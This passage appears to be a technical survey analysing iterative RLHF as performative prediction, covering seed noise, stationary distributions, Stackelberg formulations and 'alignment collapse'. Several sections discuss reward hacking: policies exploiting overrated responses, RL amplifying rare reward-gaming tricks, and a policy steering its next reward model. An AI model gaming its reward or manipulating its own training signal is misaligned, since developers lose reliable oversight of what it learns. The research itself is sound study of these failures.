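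Lee and Zrnic point out that their definitions of regret work for any map that varies with time. Their proof of the regret bound requires only that each refit bring the model closer to the current stable point by a factor that stays below 1, and that the performative risk not change too sharply with φ. If every D_λ satisfies these conditions, the bound applies to a loop with changing settings. The relaxed condition on ε does not apply, because it relies on the outside data. In the alternating example, the stable point moves by 2 every round, so the bound grows linearly with the number of rounds. The actual regret also grows linearly, by 4/9 per round.

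### Counting the settings as parameters

One reply is that this problem comes from defining the deployed model too narrowly, as φ alone. If the developers deploy the pair (φ, λ), then D(φ, λ) = D_λ(φ) is a single fixed map, and alternating between settings is just deploying different models.

This is formally correct, but refitting doesn't determine λ. The reward model's loss on a given set of comparisons depends only on φ, so it doesn't change with λ and cannot be strongly convex in the pair (φ, λ). In the example, if a can take any value from 0 to 1, every pair with φ = 2a is stable, so the enlarged problem has a line of stable points, and picking one still requires specifying a. A penalty on λ would restore strong convexity, but refitting would then return the λ that minimizes the penalty, which amounts to fixing λ in advance.

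A better version of the reply makes λ a function of φ. If developers always tune the settings for the current reward model by the same procedure, the data depend on φ alone, and a reward model is stable if retraining on the data produced after tuning leaves it unchanged. But the data may not change smoothly with φ. Suppose a run stops when its training reward falls too fast. A tiny change in φ could keep the fall just below the threshold, so the run continues for thousands more steps and ends with a very different policy. The map from φ to the data then jumps, and ε is infinite. Choosing between algorithms or between whole numbers of steps also causes jumps.

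Even continuous settings can make ε very large. Suppose learning rates of 0.0000001 and 0.000001 lead to policies with almost no responses in common, and any two different comparisons count as one unit apart. The data then move by about 1 while the learning rate moves by 0.0000009, so ε is at least about 1.1 million. Measuring the learning rate on a logarithmic scale removes this problem, but not the jumps.

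Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that look for performatively optimal models by deploying two slightly different versions and comparing their risks. For convex performative risks, their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters times √T, even when the optimal point doesn't move. The bound is already useless for a reward model with 70 million parameters, so adding five settings makes little difference. Searching over the settings alone would reduce the dimension to five, but each step would need two full rounds of policy training and labelling.

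## Random seeds and sampled prompts

Even if developers kept every setting fixed and reset the policy each round, two runs of the same round would still produce different comparisons, because both training and data collection involve random draws.

### Where the randomness enters

The loop that Wolf and colleagues ran contains draws at every step.

| Random draw | In their runs | What it affects |
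|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the comparisons | 1,000 instructions from a pool of 20,000 | The sample from D(φ) |
| Two responses per prompt | Sampled from the current policy | The sample from D(φ) |
| Labels | Simulated with the gold reward model | The sample from D(φ) |
| Reward model's output layer and batch order | New random layer each round, then five epochs of training | The refit |
| Prompts and responses during policy training | 6,000 PPO steps on sampled responses | The policy, and so D(φ) itself |

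With human raters the labels are random too, because two people can disagree about the same pair.

Noise from the prompts, responses and labels averages out as developers collect more comparisons. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the share measured from 1,000 comparisons is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, and the share from 100,000 by about 0.15.

In RLHF, a single policy writes every response in a round, so noise from policy training affects all the data and does not average out across responses. By contrast, a bank has thousands of applicants, and if some of them misread the scoring rule, the others make up for it.

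Suppose a training run samples 100,000 responses, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a trick that the reward model overrates. About 37% of seeds never sample the trick, so training cannot reinforce it. Some of the others may end with a policy that uses it constantly. With a million comparisons from the finished policy, we could measure precisely what it writes, but we still wouldn't know what another seed would have produced.

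*SimHack* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can discover and quickly amplify initially rare ways of gaming the reward. It also shows that the timing isn't entirely random. Using a small number of reference runs on coding tasks, it predicted when such behaviour would become dominant with a median error of 11.3%. Chance should matter most for behaviours so rare that they are sampled only a few times in a whole run.

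The total noise in a refit therefore has two parts:

σ² = s²(seed) + s²(sample)/n,

where n is the number of comparisons. As an illustration, let s(seed) be 0.1 and s(sample) be 2. With 400 comparisons, each part contributes 0.1 and σ is 0.14. With 40,000 comparisons, σ is still 0.10, so a hundred times as many labels reduce the noise by less than a third.

The reward model's own random draws fall in between. They make no difference if the loss has a unique minimum and training reaches it, but a neural network trained for five epochs isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions, however much data it sees.

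### Averaging over seeds or fixing one

A random training operator gives a different data distribution D(φ, ξ) for each set of draws ξ, but performative prediction needs one distribution per model. There are two ways to get one.

One is to average over the draws:

D̄(φ) = E[D(φ, ξ)], with the average taken over ξ.

The average D̄(φ) defines a proper distribution map, but the loop never trains on it, and a refit on it can differ from every refit that could actually happen. In the example where raters like 200-word responses best and the reward model can only multiply length by a weight, suppose that the same reward model leads to a policy that writes about 150 words for half of the seeds and about 250 for the other half. The refit gives a weight of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. In the averaged data, the two kinds of comparison cancel, so the best fit is a weight of 0, which no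 single round would produce.

The other way is to fix ξ. Then D(φ, ξ) is a function of φ, but it can jump. Suppose the sampler chooses token A when a random number u falls below A's probability, and token B otherwise. With a fixed seed, u is the same in every run. If u is 0.5, raising A's probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes the token from B to A. The rest of that response changes, the response receives a different score, and all later updates start from a slightly different policy.

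Even a tiny change in φ is likely to cause at least one such flip, because a run samples so many tokens. If a run samples 10 million tokens and the change moves each token's probability by one ten-millionth, the expected number of flips is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. At a jump, the sensitivity ε is infinite, and a stable point may not exist.

Averaging over seeds smooths out these jumps. If no token's probability moves by more than one billionth, the chance that any of 10 million sampled tokens changes is at most 1%, so the averaged distribution moves by at most about 1%. The averaged map is therefore continuous, but developers only see data sampled with particular seeds, and the map for a fixed seed can be discontinuous.

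The effect of a single flip may grow rather than fade as training continues, since evidence from pretraining suggests that small differences grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models with 300 million parameters in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did, nearly as large as the 0.0082 when both varied.

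### Does fixing the seed work in practice?

In some systems, fixing the random seed makes training repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026), a framework for training robots in simulation, ran the same hovering task five times with one seed and got identical parameters at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the final return varied by about 7% of its mean.

Language models often train on several GPUs, where the order of rounding operations can vary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) separated this effect from the effect of the seed, using a base model with 8 billion parameters. It trained five reward models with different seeds and five more with the seed fixed at 42, then measured each model's improvement over the base on a standard benchmark.

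| Standard deviation of the improvement | Five seeds | One seed, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, overall | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Reward model, on near-tied responses | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Policy trained with DPO, overall | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Fixing the seed removed most of the variation in the reward models. But policies trained on a fixed set of preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO) varied as much with a fixed seed as with different seeds. A fixed-seed map for that training would therefore be only approximately a function.

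The same experiment shows that repeating one seed can hide variation between seeds. On safety questions, the five runs with seed 42 improved by 0.546 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The five runs with different seeds improved by 0.453 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Repeating seed 42 therefore gives a precise estimate of an outcome about 2.6 standard deviations better than the average across different seeds.

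### The loop as a Markov chain

Since neither map fully describes a random loop, the notion of a stable point needs a replacement. Suppose the developers follow a fixed protocol, with the same settings, prompt pool, raters and starting rule every round. Let the state s_k consist of the reward model, the policy (with its optimizer state, if training continues from it) and the stored comparisons. Each round computes

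s_{k+1} = H(s_k, ξ_{k+1}),

where H is the whole round and ξ_{k+1} now includes every draw in it. The draws are independent from round to round, so the next state depends on the past only through the current state. The loop is therefore a Markov chain. If the developers reset the policy and refit on the latest comparisons only, the reward model φ_k alone can serve as the state.

A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that one more round leaves unchanged. If the current state is drawn from it, the next state has the same distribution, although the state itself may change. A stable point is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one state.

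The linear example shows the difference. Let

φ_{k+1} = a + ρφ_k + σξ_{k+1},

where the ξ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Once the loop settles, the mean m satisfies m = a + ρm, so m = a/(1 − ρ), which is the old stable point. The variance V satisfies V = ρ²V + σ², since the noise is independent of φ_k. The standard deviation is therefore

σ/√(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.5 this is 1.15σ, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 2.29σ. With the same noise in each round, the loop with stronger feedback varies about twice as much, although the convergence theorem covers both.

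The wandering is hard to see from one round to the next. The typical change between consecutive reward models is σ√(2/(1 + ρ)), which is 1.15σ at ρ = 0.5 and 1.03σ at ρ = 0.9, so the loop that strays further looks slightly steadier. After a disturbance, the loop takes about seven rounds to get halfway back to the mean at ρ = 0.9 and one round at ρ = 0.5. In both loops, a developer who refits the reward model will never get the same φ back.

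### When a stationary distribution exists

Two loops can start from different models and use the same random draws. If each round shrinks the expected distance between their reward models by a factor r below 1, and the noise has a finite mean, both loops approach the same unique stationary distribution regardless of their starting models. In the linear example, r is ρ. This is the earlier contraction argument applied to distributions over models.

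An RLHF loop can easily fail this condition because of the flips described above. If a flip leaves two runs one unit apart, the flips' contribution to r is the number of sampled tokens times the change in each token's probability per unit of φ. With 10 million tokens, r stays below 1 only if that change is smaller than one ten-millionth.

A weaker condition is enough for convergence. Suppose that in every round, whatever the current reward model, the next one has probability at least c > 0 of being drawn from the same fixed distribution. Then the loop has a unique stationary distribution, and after k rounds its distribution over reward models is within (1 − c)ᵏ of the stationary one in total variation.

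Exact policies meet this condition if the developers reset the policy each round, refit on the latest comparisons only, and sample without dropping unlikely tokens. If the scores for any prompt differ by at most R, the exact policy gives each response at least exp(−R/κ) times its probability under the reference policy. A round with n comparisons contains 2n responses, so c is at least exp(−2nR/κ). With R = 1, κ = 1 and n = 1,000, this bound is exp(−2,000), and with κ = 0.0001 it is exp(−20,000,000). A stationary distribution therefore exists, but the bound is too small to show that a real loop would approach it within any number of rounds that developers could run.

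Other protocols break the argument altogether:

- With a warm start and no KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt stays that way. The loop can then have many stationary distributions, and which one it reaches depends on its history.
- If the developers keep every comparison, the stored data grow each round, so the full state never settles. The reward model still might.
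- If ρ is 1 in some direction, the noise accumulates and the spread after k rounds is σ√k. Comparisons leave a constant added to all scores unconstrained, so a reward model that developers keep updating can drift in that direction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* updates a set of reward heads as data arrive, and adds a penalty that keeps each head's scores centred near zero for this reason.
- If the prompts, raters or settings change over time, H changes too, and the stationary distribution moves or ceases to exist.

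### Smaller steps and pooled data

Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, applied Markov chains to performative prediction directly. Their motivating case is a loan applicant who needs months to build up a credit history after the bank changes its rule. Each new data point depends on the previous one and on the current model:

z_{k+1} ~ P_φ(z_k, ·).

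If the bank kept φ fixed forever, the data would settle into D(φ). Instead, the bank takes one gradient step of size η_k after every data point and deploys the result. The data therefore lag behind the model, which biases the gradients.

Li and Wai proved that the loop still approaches the stable point φₛ under the usual condition, ε < γ/β. The expected squared distance to φₛ is at most a term that dies out plus a constant times the step size η_k. That constant grows with the time the data take to settle. With a fixed step size, the models keep moving within a band around φₛ. If the step size shrinks like 1/k, so does the expected squared distance.

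In one simulation, the data had mean 10 + 0.1φ and a standard deviation of 50, and each data point was a weighted average of the previous point and a new draw. The models approached the stable point of 11.1 at the predicted rate. In a credit simulation where applicants adapted gradually, convergence was slightly slower when they adapted more slowly.

In RLHF, the policy corresponds to the applicant and the reward model to the bank. The theorem requires the effect of the starting point to fade for every fixed φ, but it doesn't fade for a warm-started policy that has stopped sampling the alternatives. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, and Li and Wai remark that without one the stable solution may not be well defined.

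Their result does explain how a loop can reduce its noise. In the linear example, a full refit on the latest round is a gradient step of size 1. The developers could instead move a tenth of the way towards each refit, or refit on all rounds so far, which is equivalent to a step of size 1/k in round k. The table gives the standard deviation around the stable point, calculated for this example.

| Update | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
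|---|---|---|
| Refit on the latest round, long run | 1.15σ | 2.29σ |
| Move a tenth of the way to each refit, long run | 0.32σ | 0.71σ |
| Refit on all rounds so far, after 15 rounds | 0.50σ | 1.03σ |

Pooling also averages out the seed effects, because each round's policy comes from a new set of draws. This gives developers a reason to divide their labelling budget over several rounds instead of collecting all the comparisons from one policy. But the gain comes slowly when feedback is strong. At ρ = 0.9, halving the spread by pooling eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Taking small steps is also slow. If each round moves a tenth of the way at ρ = 0.9, a disturbance takes 69 rounds to halve.

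### What finite samples guarantee

The guarantee that Perdomo and colleagues proved for finite samples covers only noise that shrinks. To bring the models within a distance δ of the stable point, the bank needs on the order of

log(t/p)/(εδ)ᵐ

samples in round t, where m is the dimension of the data and p is the accepted probability of failure. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.25, the denominator is 0.1ᵐ, so ten-dimensional data already need about 10 billion samples, before the logarithm and constants.

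This many samples are needed because the proof requires the sample to be close to the whole distribution in earth mover's distance. In the linear example only the average matters, so far fewer samples are enough. While the model is further than δ from the stable point, the sampling error is too small to cancel the contraction. Once the model is within δ, it may move in any direction but cannot leave that region.

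The proof assumes that each round's samples are independent draws from D(φ). With a random training operator, they come from D(φ, ξ), where ξ is the seed, so collecting more samples does not remove the seed's effect.

### How much do runs differ?

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

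The reward models disagreed much more when the researchers used them to choose among responses. On summarization and a dialogue task, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time, at every model size. As RLHF on summarization progressed, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also agreed less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

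Reward models that shared a pretrained base agreed more than those built on different pretraining seeds. An RLHF loop normally refits from the same base each round, so the disagreement between pretraining seeds is larger than the noise within one loop. Developers can measure the noise within a loop with little compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model and used the variance of their scores for the same response to estimate uncertainty.

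For policies, most recent measurements come from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, not from RLHF, and they vary widely. *WinDOM* (2026) ran GRPO with three seeds from the same checkpoint on a task of locating elements on a screen. Accuracy on three test sets differed between seeds by 0.4 to 0.9 points. On code writing, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

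Results were less consistent in *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained policies on two reward objectives with three seeds each and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their written reasoning. For one objective, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds, so even its sign varied.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. An experiment with only a few seeds can also miss occasional failures. If one run in five fails, a three-seed experiment will have no failures 51% of the time.

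Policies with similar average scores can write different responses, and D(φ) depends on those responses. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on competition mathematics, using three seeds. The policy with the lowest accuracy on a single attempt (7.6%, against 8.4% and 8.7%) solved the most problems when it had 256 attempts (47.8%, against 43.3% and 44.4%). Its answers were apparently more varied, so a refit on its responses would use different comparisons.

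*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that GRPO adds its own randomness because runs with different seeds sample different answers, and so receive different rewards, even on the same training corpus.

Not all apparent seed effects come from training, however. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds, then listed the problems that each version rarely solved. With 32 attempts per problem, the lists from different seeds had an average overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists made from separate sets of attempts by the same trained model overlapped by 0.798, so about 81% of the disagreement appeared without any change in training. They estimated that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

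Larger models may be less affected by the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. If policy training behaves similarly, the 410-million-parameter policies that Wolf and colleagues used would show more seed noise than a production model.

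## Two trained models with different objectives

Even with fixed settings and no randomness, RLHF would differ from the lender's problem. The bank trains one model, and applicants respond to it for their own reasons. RLHF developers train both the reward model, to predict raters' choices, and the policy, to score well on the reward model. Neither objective is the same as the developers' goal of good answers, so "optimal" means something different in RLHF than in the lender's problem.

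### The easiest data to predict

Under the definition Wolf and colleagues use, the performatively optimal reward model has the lowest loss on responses from the policy trained against it. The definition doesn't account for the quality of those responses, so a reward model can do well by leading to comparisons that are easy to predict.

Suppose every answer is either good or bad. Raters prefer a good answer to a bad one 95% of the time, and pick at random between two answers of the same kind. Reward model A leads to a policy that writes only good answers, so every comparison is a coin toss and the loss is 0.69. Reward model B leads to an even mix of good and bad answers. Half of its pairs contain one of each, and B predicts those correctly 95% of the time, for a loss of 0.20. The other half are coin tosses, so B's average loss is 0.45.

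| The policy writes | Pairs with one good and one bad answer | Performative risk | Raters prefer its answer to one from the even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good answers (A) | 0% | 0.69 | 72.5% |
| An even mix (B) | 50% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Only bad answers | 0% | 0.69 | 27.5% |

Model B has lower performative risk than model A, although raters prefer A's answers. Performative risk is also the same for a policy that writes only good answers and one that writes only bad ones.

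Exactly optimized policies can produce this case. Suppose the reference policy writes good answers 5% of the time and κ is 1. Reward model B matches the raters and scores good answers 2.94 points above bad ones. This multiplies the odds of a good answer by 19, making good and bad answers equally likely. B's performative risk is 0.45, and no other score gap gives a lower one. A reward model that exaggerates the gap to 7.5 points gives 99% good answers and a risk of 0.69. If the developers instead kept B and lowered κ to 0.39, the policy would also write 99% good answers, and B's performative risk would rise to 0.68.

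At least one proposed algorithm uses the performative risk as the reward model's objective. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) treats RLHF as a nested optimisation problem, with the reward model on the upper level and the policy on the lower. The upper level minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on samples from the policy trained on that reward model.

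The developers need the prediction loss to train the reward model and a different measure to judge the result. If the loss were instead the negative of the raters' true score for a response, the optimal reward model would be the one whose policy writes the best answers. But this loss doesn't depend on φ once the data are given, so every reward model fits equally well and refitting gives no basis for choosing among them.

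### The policy as the deployed model

One can also treat the policy as the deployed model and the reward model as part of the environment that reacts to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) develops the theory for this case. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with its own reward function and transition probabilities. Let V(π, π′) be the average return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π, π). A performatively stable policy is a best policy for the environment it produces.

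In RLHF, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token. In a single-turn exchange, the transitions never change, so only the reward function changes in response to the policy. In a longer conversation, users' replies are also transitions, and they could change with the policy.

This reading solves much of the problem with the distribution map. If the prompts, raters and sampling rules are fixed, a policy's weights determine the distribution of its comparisons. Warm starts, training settings and random seeds still affect which policy comes next, but they no longer affect the distribution of data a given policy produces.

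A two-action example by Mandal and colleagues shows how stable and optimal policies differ. A policy chooses action a with probability p and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εp for a and ½ + εp for b, so b is better whenever p > 0. The only stable policy always chooses b and earns ½. The average reward is ½ + εp(1 − 2p), which is highest at p = ¼, because sometimes choosing a raises the reward for b by enough to make up for the lower reward from a.

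In RLHF, a policy that did this would write lower-scoring answers because they lead the next reward model to give higher scores. Its value V(π, π) is the average score from a reward model refitted to its own responses, and that score may not track quality. The value may also not be well defined, because comparisons between responses to a prompt don't change if the same constant is added to all their scores. If the developers centred the scores so that each policy's own responses averaged zero, every policy would have a value of zero. Centring on a fixed set of reference responses avoids this, provided the reward model has data on them.

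Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated optimization converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the objective includes a strong enough quadratic penalty on how often the policy takes each action in each state. For single-turn RLHF with whole responses as actions, their condition requires a penalty weight above 24·S^1.5·ε, where S is the number of prompts and ε is how sensitive the rewards are to the policy.

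The bound is very loose for language models. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two possible answers each, and switching the policy from one answer to the other moves each answer's score by 0.01 points. Then ε is 10 and the weight must exceed 7.6 million. At that weight, if one answer scored a full point above the other, the policy would write the better one 50.007% of the time. As with the conditions on the reward model, the guarantee covers only policies that barely respond to the reward.

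In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the environment's next version depend on its current version as well as on the deployed policy, as Brown and colleagues did for performative prediction. A policy is stable if it is a best policy for the environment that settles when the policy stays in place. This setup fits a reward model that developers update with a few gradient steps instead of refitting from scratch. It fits a reward model trained on pooled comparisons less well, because the next version of that model depends on the stored comparisons and not only on the previous version's scores.

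Their new algorithm delays retraining, like that of Brown and colleagues, but it trains on samples from all the rounds between retrainings, giving more weight to later ones. The gain is largest when the environment changes slowly. By their formula, spreading the data over ten rounds, each 10% larger than the last, cuts the samples needed in any one round to about 15% of what would be needed if all the data came from the final round.

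### A policy that anticipates the next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what the policy would do if its training took the next refit into account. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can. The policy leads and the reward model follows:

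maximise F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ).

J is the usual KL-penalized score, and L is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. Since θ affects F both directly and through the refitted reward model, the gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ).

The direct part, ∂J/∂θ, is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO and similar methods estimate while holding the reward model fixed. The rest is the steering term, which measures how a change in the policy changes the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score.

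To calculate dφ*/dθ, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero at the best fit, whatever the policy. Differentiating that condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. They then show that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary policy training against a different reward:

r_φ(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

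Here I(x, y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y) is the influence of a response, the rate at which the fitted parameters move when that response gets more weight in the training data. The vector g is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses. So the correction estimates how much the policy's average score would rise if y got more weight in the reward model's training data. If the reward model scores y too highly, training on y usually lowers the score, and the correction is negative.

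The policy in this game still maximises a reward model's score, but in a simple case foresight does lead to better answers. In this case, raters give each response a numerical rating, and the reward model fits these ratings by least squares with a free constant term. The fitted scores then have the same average as the true ratings on the policy's responses. So F equals the average true rating minus the KL penalty, and a policy that follows the full gradient optimises quality directly. Comparisons don't guarantee this, because they don't fix the level of the scores. Gauthier and colleagues extend their formulas to comparisons between a policy response and one from a fixed reference policy. If both responses come from the current policy, there is an additional steering term.

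### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to describe what happens when developers drop the steering term, as they do in standard repeated RLHF. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and refitting the reward model doesn't bring the policy back to the optimum of the game. They say that refitting reinforces the errors, but their appendix gives a more plausible mechanism. Refitting corrects the overrated responses, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the reward model has not yet been trained on.

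An idealized version of their linear simulation shows where such a loop can end up. An answer is a vector y with 50 coordinates, of which only three matter to the raters. True quality peaks at 10 when those three equal 2 and the rest are zero. The reward model scores an answer as w·y, and a penalty of 0.1‖y‖² replaces the KL term. In each round, the policy moves to its best response, which is a multiple of w, and the refit adds a multiple of that response to w. Both therefore stay on the line set by the initial weights. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy settles past the best point on that line.

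With the paper's settings and typical initial weights, the final quality is about 3.9. The best point on the line has a quality of about 6.1, and a policy that anticipated the refit would leave the line and reach almost 10. These figures follow from the paper's formulas but don't appear in it. Where the standard loop settles, the reward model scores the policy's answer correctly and gives it the highest score of any answer. The loop therefore ends at a stable pair of the kind that performative prediction describes, even though the quality there is poor.

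The simulation used single gradient steps instead of best responses. The standard policy also exploited the irrelevant coordinates and lost quality, while the corrected policy came close to the ideal answer.

### The correction and its tests

Calculating the steering term exactly would require inverting H, which is infeasible for a large model. The proposed method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), replaces H with the identity matrix and uses the gradient of each response's own score instead of the average gradient g. For numerical ratings, the correction becomes

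−(r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r_φ(x, y)‖²,

where U is the true rating. It lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. This "relaxed" version needs the true ratings, which developers don't have for every response. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how the score changed between the last two reward models, on the assumption that a falling score means the response was overrated.

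Gauthier and colleagues tested the relaxed version over 4,000 rounds, with a small neural network as the reward model and answers with 10 coordinates. Across five random seeds, the standard policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it.

They also varied the reward model and the stored data in the standard loop. Collapse largely disappeared when the hidden layers had 256 units instead of 32. Storing up to 500 recent samples instead of 50 didn't reliably prevent collapse, but keeping the full history let the policy approach the best answer. So dropping the steering term isn't enough to cause collapse. If the reward model can match the raters everywhere and has the data to do so, its error on every response is zero. Putting more weight on any response then doesn't change the fit, so the steering term is zero. This is also the case where r*, the reward model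 that matches the raters exactly, is stable under any map.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and a pretrained reward model with only its last layer trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same Llama model acted as the rater. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

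| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on a general knowledge test stayed near 49% for all three policies.

The relaxed version had an advantage besides foresight. It used the simulated rater's preferences on all eight candidates when choosing an answer, whereas standard RLHF used them only to label the chosen one. The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its gain is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, which would be 0.057 two-sided, and all training runs used a single seed. The simulated rater also preferred answers to which the Llama model assigned high probability, while the final judge assessed truthfulness. A win on TruthfulQA therefore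 doesn't show directly that the policy served its raters better.

### The function requirement returns

The steering term exists only if φ*(θ) is a function, meaning that each policy's data have one best-fitting reward model. Gauthier and colleagues ensure this by assuming that L is strongly convex in φ for every policy. They checked this assumption at 81 points during training in their neural-network simulation. It failed every time, because the smallest eigenvalue of H, which strong convexity requires to be positive, was negative, reaching −10.2. Even so, the corrections with and without H⁻¹ pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

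The two readings of the loop therefore require different mappings to be functions. If the reward model is the deployed model, each reward model must lead to one policy, but the policy also depends on warm starts, settings and seeds. If the policy is the deployed model, each policy must lead to one reward model, which fails when several reward models fit equally well. In the earlier flattery example, the policy's comparisons are equally consistent with a reward model that overrates flattery and one that doesn't, yet the two would train very different policies.

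### Which side leads

Publications differ on which side is the leader in RLHF. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a method with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the reward model's designer the leader and the policy optimizer the follower, and treats reward hacking as the follower exploiting a badly specified commitment.

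Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speed of the two sides determines which one leads. If one side updates much more often, it reaches its best response between any two moves of the slower side. The slower side then leads, because it sees the results of each choice only after the other has reacted. One of their examples is a group of ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log back on. The drivers lead because the algorithm reacts to them within minutes.

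Which side leads can matter to both. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which people can shift their features by up to a budget B to raise their predicted outcome. With B = 2, true coefficients of length 1 and no noise, the model's loss is 0.4 when the model leads and 0.25 when the people lead. The people's gain in predicted outcome also rises, from 0.4 to 0.5. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

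In the rounds of repeated RLHF described so far, neither side is clearly slower, because each trains at length while the other stays fixed. If each came close to its optimum, the loop would alternate best responses. It could settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where each side is a best response to the other. This corresponds to a stable point in performative prediction, whereas an optimal point corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the deployed model as leader.

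Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a closely related game in robot control. A policy maximises reward inside a learned model of the world, and the world model minimises its prediction error on data that the policy collects. When both updated simultaneously, whether by jumping to their best responses or by taking small steps, learning was unstable or slow. They recommend making one the leader, which learns slowly, and the other the follower, which learns fast.

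In RLHF, either the policy or the reward model can be the leader. If the policy leads, the developers would refit the reward model almost to convergence after every few policy steps, which requires frequent labelling. If the reward model leads, they would train the policy fully against each reward model but change the reward model only a little between rounds. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) sets up both versions for learning from demonstrations. When the reward leads, it updates the reward cautiously on the whole history of the policy's behaviour, much like training an RLHF reward model on pooled comparisons from all rounds.

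A model that updates slowly is in the leader's position, but its training must also account for the follower's reaction. Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the derivative of the follower's response to save computation, just as standard RLHF omits the steering term. Zrnic and colleagues instead avoid the derivative by having the slow learner deploy slightly altered models, wait for the reaction, and use the resulting losses to choose its next step.

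The choice of leader also determines which objective the loop optimizes. A slow reward model that learned from its own prediction loss in this way would move towards the performative optimum, which in the example with models A and B would lead to the even mix of good and bad answers. A slow policy that learned from its score after each refit would move towards better answers if the refitted scores matched true quality on average. To get such scores, the developers would need ratings, or comparisons against fixed reference responses, as well as comparisons between the policy's own answers.

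## Stability without a fixed distribution map

Each definition of stability so far relies on something that an RLHF loop may lack. A stable point requires a distribution map, a stable pair requires a transition map, and a stationary distribution requires the same protocol in every round. When a loop lacks these, the best way to define stability is to judge the whole sequence of reward models rather than look for one that refitting leaves unchanged. Farina and Perdomo do this with tools from online learning, the study of algorithms that must choose a model in each round before receiving that round's data.

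### Regret and stable mixtures

An online learning algorithm picks a model φₜ in round t and then faces a loss function ℓₜ. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓₜ(φₜ) − min_φ Σ ℓₜ(φ), with both sums over rounds 1 to T.

An algorithm has vanishing regret if Regret_T/T approaches zero for any sequence of losses, even if an opponent picks each ℓₜ after seeing φₜ. In performative prediction, the environment takes the opponent's place. The loss in round t is ℓ(z; φ) on data z drawn from D(φₜ), so it depends on the model the algorithm just deployed.

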